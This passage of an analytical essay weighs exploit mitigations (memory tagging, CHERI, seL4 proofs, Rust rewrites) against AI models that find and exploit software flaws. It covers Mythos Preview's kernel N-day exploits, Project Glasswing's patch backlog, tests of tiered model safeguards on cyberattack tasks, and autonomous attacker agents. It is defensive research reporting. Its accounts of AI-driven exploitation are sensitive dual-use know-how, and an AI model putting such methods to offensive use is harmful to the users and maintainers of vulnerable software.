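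| Tag checks, Mac with MIE | The flaws were of a kind the checks do not cover | Repair the flaws, or prevent that kind of mistake |
| Memory tags, Google Pixel | Timing revealed the tags | Change the processor's design |

Only the Pixel's tags failed in a way that undermines the defence against every flaw, and a software update may not fix them. The FreeBSD gaps came from incomplete deployment. The Mac result falls between the two, because Apple had deployed the defence thoroughly but memory tagging cannot detect every misuse of memory.

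Several measures also held. Calif's attack did not change the order in which the kernel's code runs, which suggests that signed pointers made the more traditional attack unattractive. Kimi K3 ran into the same signatures, and into the protected memory that holds users' privileges. On FreeBSD, non-executable memory gave limited protection by forcing the exploit to rely on code already in the kernel.

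### Does closing the gaps restore the barrier?

If attackers mostly go around strong defences, a defender can reply that closing the gaps would make those defences as strong as their designers promised. The FreeBSD case is the strongest support for this view. With a canary in that function, one flaw would not have been enough, and the model would also have needed a way to read a secret it could not guess. Adding the canary requires changing a compiler setting and makes the code somewhat slower.

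Linux shows roughly what happens once such gaps are closed. Its developers closed them years ago, and attackers from outside then failed, at least in April. Attackers who already had a foothold on the machine had to find two, three or four flaws, and did. How much protection closing these gaps restores therefore depends on how many other flaws attackers can reach. A file server that outsiders can contact in only a few ways gains a lot, while a laptop or a shared server on which strangers run their own programs gains less.

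Apple's experience supports the reply less well. The company designed its defence with gaps in mind, and even persuaded Arm to revise the design. The defence still left flaws that the tags cannot detect, and repairing Calif's two did not prevent more jailbreaks in the autumn. Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) counted 273 flaws of all kinds in a single round of Apple's updates and attributed such numbers to AI-assisted discovery. Most of these would probably not help an attacker get past MIE, but if even one or two in a hundred did, each round of that size would contain several. Repairs do shrink the supply of flaws, and the speed matters more for MIE than for FreeBSD's missing canary, which the developers only have to add once.

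Complete coverage is also hard to reach. MIE's tag checks need a recent chip, so older iPhones have only the allocator. Apple lets other developers use MIE in their apps, but they have to turn it on, and a messaging app without it is a natural entry point for spyware.

Some attacks do not involve memory errors. In August, Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026) described a flaw that might let somebody on the same network log in to a Mac's Screen Sharing without valid credentials. Tag checks do not prevent this kind of flaw. Four days after that update, Calif published *Password Fiction*, about two exploits that took full control of a Mac from another computer without logging in, and said the work took four hours. The title suggests mistakes in checking passwords. Calif's exploit against MIE had taken about five days and required an account on the machine.

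The two periods are not a controlled comparison, because the second depended on finding the right mistakes. But they suggest that dealing with MIE took Calif's experts real effort, and that an attacker who only wants control of a Mac may have quicker options. A defender who has closed every gap in memory protection would still have to look for mistakes like these, and more tagging would not help find them.

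Apple can also try to prevent the flaws that tags cannot detect. A memory-safe language does not normally let a program read memory it has not filled, or treat one kind of data as another. Apple already writes new code in Swift, its own memory-safe language. In June 2026, Calif published a study of Swift inside Apple's kernel.

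## Can software be built so that attacker skill does not matter?

When Apple or FreeBSD closes one gap, attackers look for another, and better models let them search faster. Skill at searching does not help them if there is nothing to find. A sound defence aims for this by proving that an attacker limited to a stated list of abilities cannot break a stated property of the program. A solver gave this kind of guarantee for one length check when it proved that no message length is both above 48 and at most 48, so no number of attempts can get an overlong text past that check.

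### One program written twice

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gives such a proof for a program short enough to print on one page. The program stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made up of a password and a secret that a user sends as 32-bit numbers. Whoever later sends the same password gets the secret back, and the program deletes the pair. Someone who doesn't know a password should only be able to guess it, which works about once in 4.3 billion tries.

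Dullien wrote two versions of the program. One keeps the pairs in a long row of memory cells and searches it from the start for every request. The other is faster because it uses linked lists, which store each pair beside the address of the next one, so the program can skip empty cells.

The attacker in the proof is stronger than most real ones. They can pause the program once, at any moment, flip any one bit in memory and let the program continue. They cannot flip bits in seven cells that represent the processor's registers, the small stores inside the processor that attackers normally cannot corrupt.

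A single bit flip lets an attacker steal another user's secret from the linked-list version. The flip changes a stored address, so the program reads one kind of number as another while handling ordinary requests. Dullien calls a program in such an unintended state a "weird machine". It still follows its own instructions, but the attacker can now program it by choosing inputs, and an exploit is such a program.

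The row contains no addresses to corrupt, so a flip can alter only a password or a secret. Dullien lists five possible effects and shows that an attacker without the flip could have obtained the same answers with at most 10,000 extra requests, roughly the number needed to fill the row with dummy pairs and empty it again. The flip therefore adds at most about 1 in 430,000 to the attacker's chance of success. This limit applies to any attacker, from a student to the best AI model, because the proof covers every possible sequence of requests.

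Dullien did the proof by hand, left readers to check two intermediate steps against the code, and assumed that the program is secure when nobody corrupts its memory. The proof does not cover an attacker who can flip two bits or change the registers. The program also runs on an imaginary processor with eight kinds of instruction. Nobody has a similar proof for a browser, and Dullien expects most programs to remain exploitable.

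The attack on the linked-list version never diverts the program from its permitted paths, so perfect control-flow integrity would not have stopped the theft. Dullien also warned that blocking one attack technique may make attackers do extra work only once, since whoever works out a substitute can reuse it. He preferred mitigations that detect corruption in general and stop the program.

### Memory-safe languages

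Dullien assumes the attacker can already corrupt a bit of memory. Memory-safe languages aim to prevent that corruption. A Rust program checks each position in a list against the list's length before using it. The compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after giving it up. Together with rules about data types, these checks prevent buffer overflows, use of stale pointers, reads of uninitialized memory, and treating one type of data as another.

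*Safety at Scale* (Yasuda, 2025) reports an internal Google estimate that memory errors account for 75 per cent of the catalogued flaws used in zero-day attacks. Yasuda thinks a memory-safe language would have prevented most, if not all, of these errors.

Google's record fits this. According to SiliconANGLE, memory errors made up roughly 75 per cent of Google's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20 per cent in 2025, after the company had moved much new code to safer languages. The drop in share doesn't show how far the number of memory flaws fell. If Google had 75 memory flaws and 25 others in 2019, a 20 per cent share in 2025 would mean about 6 memory flaws if the number of others stayed the same, but 25 if it quadrupled.

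Rust's compiler cannot check the sections marked "unsafe", and the flaw that Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor was in one of them. It let a customer's virtual machine write into the host program's memory. Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker could easily use it to crash the host, and might use it in a longer chain of exploits. One model's failure to exploit it in April is weak evidence that nobody could. The maker had not yet patched the flaw, so Carlini and colleagues published only a cryptographic fingerprint of their findings, which will let others confirm later what they knew.

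Even a programmer who writes no unsafe code relies on unsafe code that others wrote. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes flaws that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found in that library, which nearly every Rust program uses, with an AI scanning system. Some let code written entirely in safe Rust corrupt memory. Bae attributes the flaws to unsafe library code that wrongly relied on other code not to stop halfway with an error, on programmers' own functions to behave correctly, or on the operating system. For example, a library function might move an item out of a list, run a function that the programmer supplied, and put the item back. If the supplied function fails, the list may be left in a state that the library was not written to handle.

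Bae still thinks Rust's high standard is worth keeping. A flaw in the standard library is also easier to fix than the same mistake scattered through a thousand C programs, because the library's developers can repair it once and everyone else only has to rebuild their programs with the new version.

Many Rust programs also call old C libraries, which Rust's rules do not cover. Rewriting a browser's JavaScript engine in Rust would not guarantee that the machine code the engine generates is safe.

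### Capability hardware

For C code that nobody will rewrite soon, a processor can enforce some of the same rules. The best-known design is CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and SRI International. It replaces each pointer with a capability, which holds the address, the limits of the memory the program may reach through it, and what the program may do there. A program can make a narrower capability from one it already holds, but never a wider one. If ordinary data overwrites part of a capability, the hardware marks the capability as invalid and refuses to use it.

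On a kiosk with CHERI, the capability for the visitor's name covers sixteen bytes, so a sixty-letter name stops the program at the seventeenth letter. Memory tagging would catch the same mistake by comparing tags, but an attacker might guess or learn those tags, whereas guessing doesn't help against CHERI because its limits are not secret.

CHERI also has gaps. If the name and the staff flag belong to one record, and the program passes around a capability for the whole record, an overlong name can still overwrite the flag. Compilers can set narrower limits for each field, but some existing programs break when they do. A capability also remains valid after the program frees the memory it refers to, so the system must find and cancel such capabilities before it reuses the memory, which takes time. Like memory tagging, CHERI does not stop a program from confusing one kind of data with another.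 It also needs new processors, which few people own.

In *Memory Safety at Scale*, a talk at a CHERI event, Rebert (2026) says that bounds checking has become practical in C++, but that two gaps remain where such hardware might help: memory used after it is freed, and the large amount of C and C++ code that companies get from outside suppliers. Fil-C, a compiler that makes C programs memory-safe without special hardware, covers both, but programs compiled with it use up to four times as many processor cycles and perhaps three to six times as much memory. Its worst-case slowdown matches the 300 per cent that Szekeres and colleagues reported for full checking in 2014.

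Rebert's slides show the move to safe software finishing in 2060, or in 2035 if AI speeds up software work by 10 to 100 times, with a question mark on both dates. If AI progress levels off, Rebert expects companies to harden their own code but still depend on other people's C.

### The proof of seL4 and what it needs

Formal verification rules out more than memory errors. The proofs of seL4 show that about 10,000 lines of kernel code behave exactly as specified. Since the specification allows no buffer overflows, the code contains none. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, further proofs for some types of processor show that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and that the kernel stops one application from changing, reading or blocking access to another's data without permission.

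The project's record supports the proofs. The foundation says that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since the team completed the first proof in 2009. In that time the project's developers have found defects in the unverified parts, including multicore support, start-up code and hardware management code. The same community wrote both parts, so the developers' skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

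Every one of these proofs depends on assumptions, which seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out.

| The proof takes for granted that… | If this is wrong… |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | The kernel may mishandle the switch between programs and itself |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel may start in a state the proof does not cover |
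| The processor works as the model describes | No result about the software need hold |
| Devices that write to memory directly are absent or well behaved | A device or its driver could overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every way for information to leak | One application may learn another's secrets |

The foundation reasonably argues that this list is a strength, because a reviewer can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. However, the last assumption is false, as the foundation acknowledges. The proof that secrets stay private covers what the kernel stores but not how long its operations take. An application may therefore be able to learn something about another application by timing its own work, much as researchers used timing to infer the tags on Pixel phones. The proofs that applications cannot change each other's data do not depend on this assumption.

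Software alone may not be able to close timing leaks. Sison (2026) describes work on extending seL4's proofs to cover these leaks, and recalls earlier tests on Intel-type and Arm processors. None of the processors had instructions for clearing all the traces that one program leaves inside the processor for the next. Some also had no way to switch off the feature responsible, so no kernel developer, however skilled, could have closed every leak on them.

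### Isolation by design

Even a perfect kernel can run insecure programs. Isolation by design extends the idea of a sandbox to a whole system, dividing it into parts that each hold only the rights they need. On a kiosk built this way, an attacker who takes over the part that reads visitors' names controls only that part.

The attacker still has every right that the name reader had. If the designers let the name reader request any entry from the records part, so that it could greet staff by their titles, the attacker can request any entry too. Isolation keeps an attack within the rights that were granted, but it does not correct mistakes in granting them. seL4's security proofs likewise hold only if the system's builders have set up the permissions correctly. The project offers a tool that sets them up from a written description, and for some configurations there is a proof that the result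 matches the description.

The boundary between the parts also has to hold. Ordinary sandboxes and virtual machine monitors are large programs without proofs, and the flaw that Mythos Preview found was in such a boundary. seL4 offers a proven boundary, but its users still have to combine the parts safely. Anjana Rajan warns in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

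### Mistakes that break no rule

Suppose the kiosk shows a staff record to anyone who types a staff number. The program never accesses memory it shouldn't, so Rust compiles it and CHERI runs it. A proof catches the mistake only if the specification forbids showing staff records to visitors. Calif's remote attack on the Mac and the phone app that could delete text messages appear to involve flaws of this type, in which the program correctly follows a faulty rule.

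zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* lists several ways for a proof to miss what matters. It can establish the wrong theorem, or leave out a value that the attacker controls, and developers can connect a verified component wrongly to code that nobody verified. zkSecurity, which sells security reviews and verification, therefore wants reviewers to attack specifications as they would attack code.

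One example comes from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2026, people exploited two live systems of this kind because the developers had not properly finished a preparatory step, not because of any new weakness in the cryptography. In one case, friendly hackers used the flaw to rescue about $1.5 million before thieves could take it. zkSecurity says that audits usually leave this step out, and that an AI model given a very simple prompt finds the mistake at once. Attackers therefore do not need great skill to exploit an assumption that nobody has checked.

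### What a rewrite costs now

For years the main objection to memory-safe languages was the cost of rewriting old code. AI agents have reduced that cost. Bun (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript tool Bun, moved about 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. He supervised a team of agents running Claude, a model from Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and employs him. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the reason for the move was that many of Bun's bugs involved memory that the program freed too early, twice or never. In safe Rust the compiler rejects the first two errors, and the language normally frees memory automatically. A translation that keeps the old design inside unsafe sections would gain much less.

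Google tried a smaller target and took more care to check that the new code behaved like the old. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. Image files often come from strangers, so a memory error in such a library gives attackers an obvious way in. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the engineers fed the same inputs to both versions and compared the results. The Rust version ran as fast as the original, but the translation still needed human oversight. Comparing outputs covers only the inputs tested, unlike a solver's proof that two pieces of code are equivalent.

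giflib is also a small library. Jonkers (2026), in *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor*, presents Google's experiment as a test of whether such rewrites are feasible, alongside Google's funding for people who maintain Rust replacements for common C libraries.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, doubts that the price of translation was ever the main obstacle. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) discusses two AI-written versions, one of which reportedly cost $8,600. He points out that models had trained on curl's code for years, and that the agents could work against thorough documentation and thousands of tests until everything passed. Many projects lack such documentation and tests. Josh Aas of ISRG likewise expects AI to help most where a project has comprehensive tests. Stenberg's larger argument is that curl owes its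 quality to years of decisions and user feedback, and a project that adopts a translation still has to maintain it for years.

The think tank IFP proposes using AI to move 100 million lines of critical code to Rust, and says that human review now takes longer than the translation. At $8,600 a project, almost any company can afford the translation. Somebody must still read the unsafe sections, where a plausible mistake by the model could reintroduce the kind of flaw the rewrite was meant to remove.

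### What a proof costs now

Writing proofs suits AI models because a small, fixed program can check the proofs. The program rejects a wrong step, however convincing it looks. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system in which a language model proposes steps, and conventional tools repair rejected steps and finish parts of the proof where the search gets stuck. The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, far more than earlier systems based on language models.

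People had already stated those theorems, though, and dividing a kernel's correctness into provable statements is a large part of the work. The theorems the system could not prove are probably harder than average, and a correctness proof with a fifth of its steps missing guarantees very little. So the result suggests that experts could hand over much of the routine labour, but it doesn't suggest that a company could order a proof of its existing software.

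Conventional automation has also reduced the effort of verification. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), the verification company Proofcraft raised the share of Arm platforms covered by seL4's proofs from 13 to 90 per cent in one year, mainly by making the proofs general enough to reuse. One new platform needed no work from proof specialists.

astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, expects more advanced AI to remove many of the practical barriers to verification, but not all. Writing the specification is the hardest one to remove. A proof checker can tell whether the proof matches the specification, but not whether the specification matches what people wanted.

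### Checking the code that models write

AI-written code could also add flaws faster than rewrites remove them. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 security-related programming tasks each and judged 55.8 per cent of the 3,500 results vulnerable. They used the SMT solver Z3 and describe their findings as formal proof that attackers could exploit the code.

The evidence supports a weaker claim. The solver confirmed problems in 1,055 samples, or 30 per cent. The other 900 or so flagged samples only matched patterns that Blain and Noiseux's tool associates with mistakes. For a typical memory flaw, the solver looked for any 32-bit number that would make a size calculation wrap around, as the length of 240 did in the earlier example. Such a number nearly always exists if the code has no check. The formula did not test whether an attacker could supply the number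 or whether the rest of a real program would reject it. C programs on most current computers do this calculation in 64 bits, where the paper's example value would not wrap.

Blain and Noiseux built test programs for seven chosen flaws, and six of the programs failed as predicted. They founded the company that makes the tool and tested mostly older or cheaper models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their figure is best read as the share of samples that lack a precaution a careful reviewer would want.

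Telling the models to write secure code lowered the rate only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent on a smaller set of tasks. When asked to review 89 of their own solver-confirmed mistakes, the models recognised 70. Blain and Noiseux did not show them correct code for comparison, so the models may also flag it as faulty.

The breakdown by type of task is more useful for judging what a safer language could do:

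| Type of task | Share of samples judged vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Handling users' input | 56% |
| Passwords and logins | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

Even if a memory-safe language made every flaw in the arithmetic and memory tasks harmless, Blain and Noiseux's tool would still have flagged 42 per cent of the samples in the other three groups. Those mistakes include weak protection for stored passwords and database commands that contain whatever the user typed, and a model can make them as easily in Rust as in C.

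## Do defenders gain as much from the same tools?

A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but gives people time to repair it. Suppose an attacker and the maker of the library kiosk learn of a flaw on the same day. The maker needs two weeks to write a patch, and the library takes another week to install it. If the mitigations delay the attacker for a month, the library has its patch before the exploit works. If an AI agent gets past them in two days, the kiosk is open to attack for 19 days unless the maker and the library speed up too.

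AI models can also help software makers find flaws earlier and draft repairs. The remaining value of hardening therefore depends partly on whether attackers or makers speed up more.

### Why defenders may win in the end

Carlini and colleagues base their long-term optimism on the history of fuzzing. When researchers first ran fuzzers at scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. But fuzzing became a standard part of defence, and services such as OSS-Fuzz now devote large resources to testing important open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to become a standard part of defence too.

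Developers can also examine code before outsiders get it. A repair then protects every machine that installs it, however many attackers are looking for the flaw, and their exploits for that flaw stop working on those machines. In a similar forecast for Google, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) says that code should become harder to exploit than ever once companies build these models into software development, but that the transition creates a "critical window of risk".

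The comparison with fuzzing is weaker than it looks. Fuzzers only find crashes, and attackers needed specialists to turn those crashes into exploits, while developers could fix them without knowing whether they were exploitable. The shortage of exploit writers therefore held back attackers more than defenders. AI models can now do much of the exploit writing, but defenders still have to wait for people to review and install fixes.

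The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

### Why attackers may win meanwhile

An attacker needs only one working chain of flaws, and a patch protects only the machines that have installed it. The patch also helps the attacker: Carlini and colleagues call it "a roadmap to the bug" and say the only delay between disclosure and mass exploitation is the time needed to write an exploit.

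Their test of N-day flaws suggests how much of that time is left. They gave Mythos Preview 100 memory flaws in the Linux kernel that had been reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use each one to gain full control of a machine, combining it with other flaws where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, so the model exploited at least a fifth of the original list. The kernel attack described earlier, which took under a day and cost under $2,000, was one of the successful attempts.

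The model's choice of the 40 matters as well as its success rate. Kernel developers fix so many bugs that an attacker who studies each one by hand will miss most of the useful ones. But these attacks all began from an ordinary account on the machine, and because the flaws were old, the test does not show how soon after a patch an exploit would appear. Epoch's Firefox test in October came closer to measuring that delay. GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours for each exploit, working from fixes that users could not yet install. The encrypted patches that Brumley and colleagues proposed in 2008 would not have helped, because Mozilla develops Firefox in public.

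Defenders usually take longer than 48 hours. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant's Data Proves It* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attacks came on average a week before the patch. This mean can mislead because it can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers use one flaw 30 days before its patch, another 4 days after and a third 5 days after, the mean is minus seven days. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited.

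Even so, it points to a group of attacks that faster patching cannot stop, because no patch exists yet. Until one does, the victim has to rely on mitigations, limits on what an attacker can reach, or somebody noticing the attack.

### Project Glasswing and its backlog

In April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, its effort to have important software repaired before comparable models became widely available. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. At the launch, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found.

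The backlog has grown since. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the public count for open-source software in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
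| Reported flaws still open | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still open tripled. Between the two dates, developers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150. At that rate, patching all the existing reports would take nearly four years. Some reports don't need a patch, because they are false alarms or describe bugs that the developers have decided to leave alone.

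Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were still within the 90 days that developers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some patches had gone uncounted, and developers were already overloaded. The 90-day period no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have been open in November, more than two months after the period ended.

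Overload is the better explanation. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company said serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws. As of May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

Checking the findings is another bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94 per cent of those to be real. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the backlog on its limited human capacity and released a scanner that lets developers request and check findings themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to developers who wanted everything in bulk.

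This shifts the checking to people who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the project had published 34 of them by November. It had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. These figures do not directly contradict the 94 per cent, because Anthropic counts a finding as real if an outside firm reproduces the bug, even if the developers already knew about it or do not think it worth fixing. For a developer with a queue of reports, it is more useful to know how many need fixing.

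Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thinks the results fall far short of the claims made at the launch. He counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, because he uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws instead of its summary dashboard. His count may be lower than the dashboard's 629 partly because the ledger shows which program a flaw affects only after the flaw's disclosure period ends. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open. Bruce Schneier made a related complaint in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He found it strange that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding details. The details have begun to appear, but outsiders still cannot check most of the findings.

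### Companies that repair their own code

Companies that control their own code have patched flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. A separate Anthropic product scans a company's code with Opus 4.7 and proposes repairs. Its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

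The totals for Glasswing's partners are much larger, but harder to interpret. Anthropic says partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that its open-source scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical severity. The partners' total comes from a survey that only some of them answered, so Anthropic considers it an undercount. It includes confirmed flaws whether or not anyone has fixed them. Cloudflare, one of the partners, had found 2,000 flaws by May, including 400 serious ones.

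Josh Aas predicted this split in ISRG's July article, and expected attacks on the projects that fall behind to become trivial. Some projects cannot quickly get updates to their users, and others can audit their own code but not the libraries it depends on. Aas also expects AI to narrow the gap among projects that make the effort. Chrome long had more people looking for flaws than Firefox, and models are helping Firefox catch up.

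Glasswing gave defenders a head start that lasted only until GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after the project began. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in the public ledger as of early September. By then Mozilla had used its head start, but many smaller projects had not.

Limits on who may use a model can also hold back defenders. In one Anthropic test, the safeguards on Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 cyberattack tasks for ordinary users and 46 for vetted users with basic defensive access. They blocked none for users Anthropic had approved to test systems by attacking them, and the model completed 34 tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes a compromise in which customers get the results of scans by Mythos 5 but cannot use the model directly. Such limits still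 hinder attackers who want the strongest model, but not those who use an open-weight one.

### What attackers have done so far

In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. According to *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first.

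Six months later, Google found a system that had automated the whole sequence for N-days. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from asking a chatbot questions to running teams of agents. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, explains that one such system was on a server the attackers had left exposed. Whenever a widely used web application received a security fix, the system identified the repaired flaw from the changed code, wrote an exploit and launched the attack without human involvement. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, confirms that the attackers had used it against real targets.

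Brumley and colleagues automated the comparison of patches in 2008, but people still had to choose the target and turn most of the results into usable attacks. The system that Google found did those jobs too. It targeted web applications, most of which run in languages that manage memory automatically. Their typical flaws involve database commands or faulty permission checks. Canaries, address randomisation and memory tagging do not slow attacks on these flaws, so the website's owner has only as much time to patch them as the attacker needs to write the exploit.

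The few known attacks on flaws found by Anthropic follow the same pattern. By November, Garrity had traced 442 published flaws to the company and knew of attacks on two. One flaw let attackers insert their own database commands into Ghost, a publishing system, and the other let them forge a login session on a file server. Neither was a memory error. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers may have ignored the other 440 because developers patched many of them first, which was the purpose of the project. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed.

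### Can the supply of flaws run out?

Each version of a program has a finite number of flaws. Aas notes that its developers could in theory remove them all, but would probably never know they had done so.

Suppose the kiosk's developers add 10 flaws a month in new code, and each month find and repair a fifth of all the flaws present. The number of flaws settles at about 50, because at that level they repair 10 a month. If better tools let them find and repair half of the flaws each month, it settles at about 20. To get much lower, they have to add fewer flaws, either by checking new code before release or by moving to languages that prevent whole types of mistake. Some flaws are still likely to remain, so the software's security depends on how many there are and how many of them an attacker can find.

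The method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many flaws a program has. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 40 flaws, a second team finds 50 and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20, or 100. The teams have found 70 between them, so about 30 would remain undiscovered. If only two flaws had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 1,000, and the teams would have found only 88 of them.

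There are signs of such overlap. VulnCheck noticed in June that several projects had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw to them. In one case another company, AISLE, had already found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library. Anthropic's ledger also marks more than 1,600 entries as duplicates. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so these entries show that the company's scans keep finding the same bugs, not that other people are finding them while the reports wait, as Garrity suggests. Anthropic's models could be running out of flaws they can find in the scanned code, or two scans could simply have reported one bug from different starting points.

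Even a real overlap between two searches can mislead, because the fish method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Two teams using similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so their estimate of what remains will be too low. A different model may find many more, as happened with Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious, which was already a large number by the browser's usual standards. Mythos Preview then helped Mozilla find and fix 271 in a version released soon afterwards. The searches may not have been equally thorough, but a developer who stopped when the weaker model stopped finding flaws would have left many for the stronger one to find.

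Better evidence would come from running each new model on code that earlier models had already searched and developers had repaired. If a much stronger model found few serious flaws there at the same cost, attackers would have fewer flaws left to find. The age of newly found flaws would also be useful evidence. In April, Mythos Preview was still finding flaws that were 17 and 27 years old, which shows that many old flaws remained. If nearly all the flaws found in a program came from code written in the past few months, its developers would have cleared most of the backlog and could concentrate on new code. The most direct test would take the flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists and measure what share defenders had already found. A rising share would mean that both sides were finding flaws from the same shrinking supply.

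The evidence so far is mixed. The curl project has confirmed few serious reports, as one would expect for a program that many people have searched thoroughly, and Aas mentions a few other projects in which models find little. Firefox had received months of intensive repairs by October, but GLM-5.3 reportedly still escaped the browser's sandbox through an unpublished flaw.

Hardening makes it more valuable to repair some flaws, even if others remain. Suppose an attack on a browser needs three kinds of flaw, and repairs have cut the chance of finding a usable flaw of each kind from 90 to 50 per cent. If the three chances are independent, the chance of completing the attack falls from 73 to about 13 per cent. In a web application where a single flaw gives an attacker everything, the same repairs would only lower the chance of a successful attack from 90 to 50 per cent.
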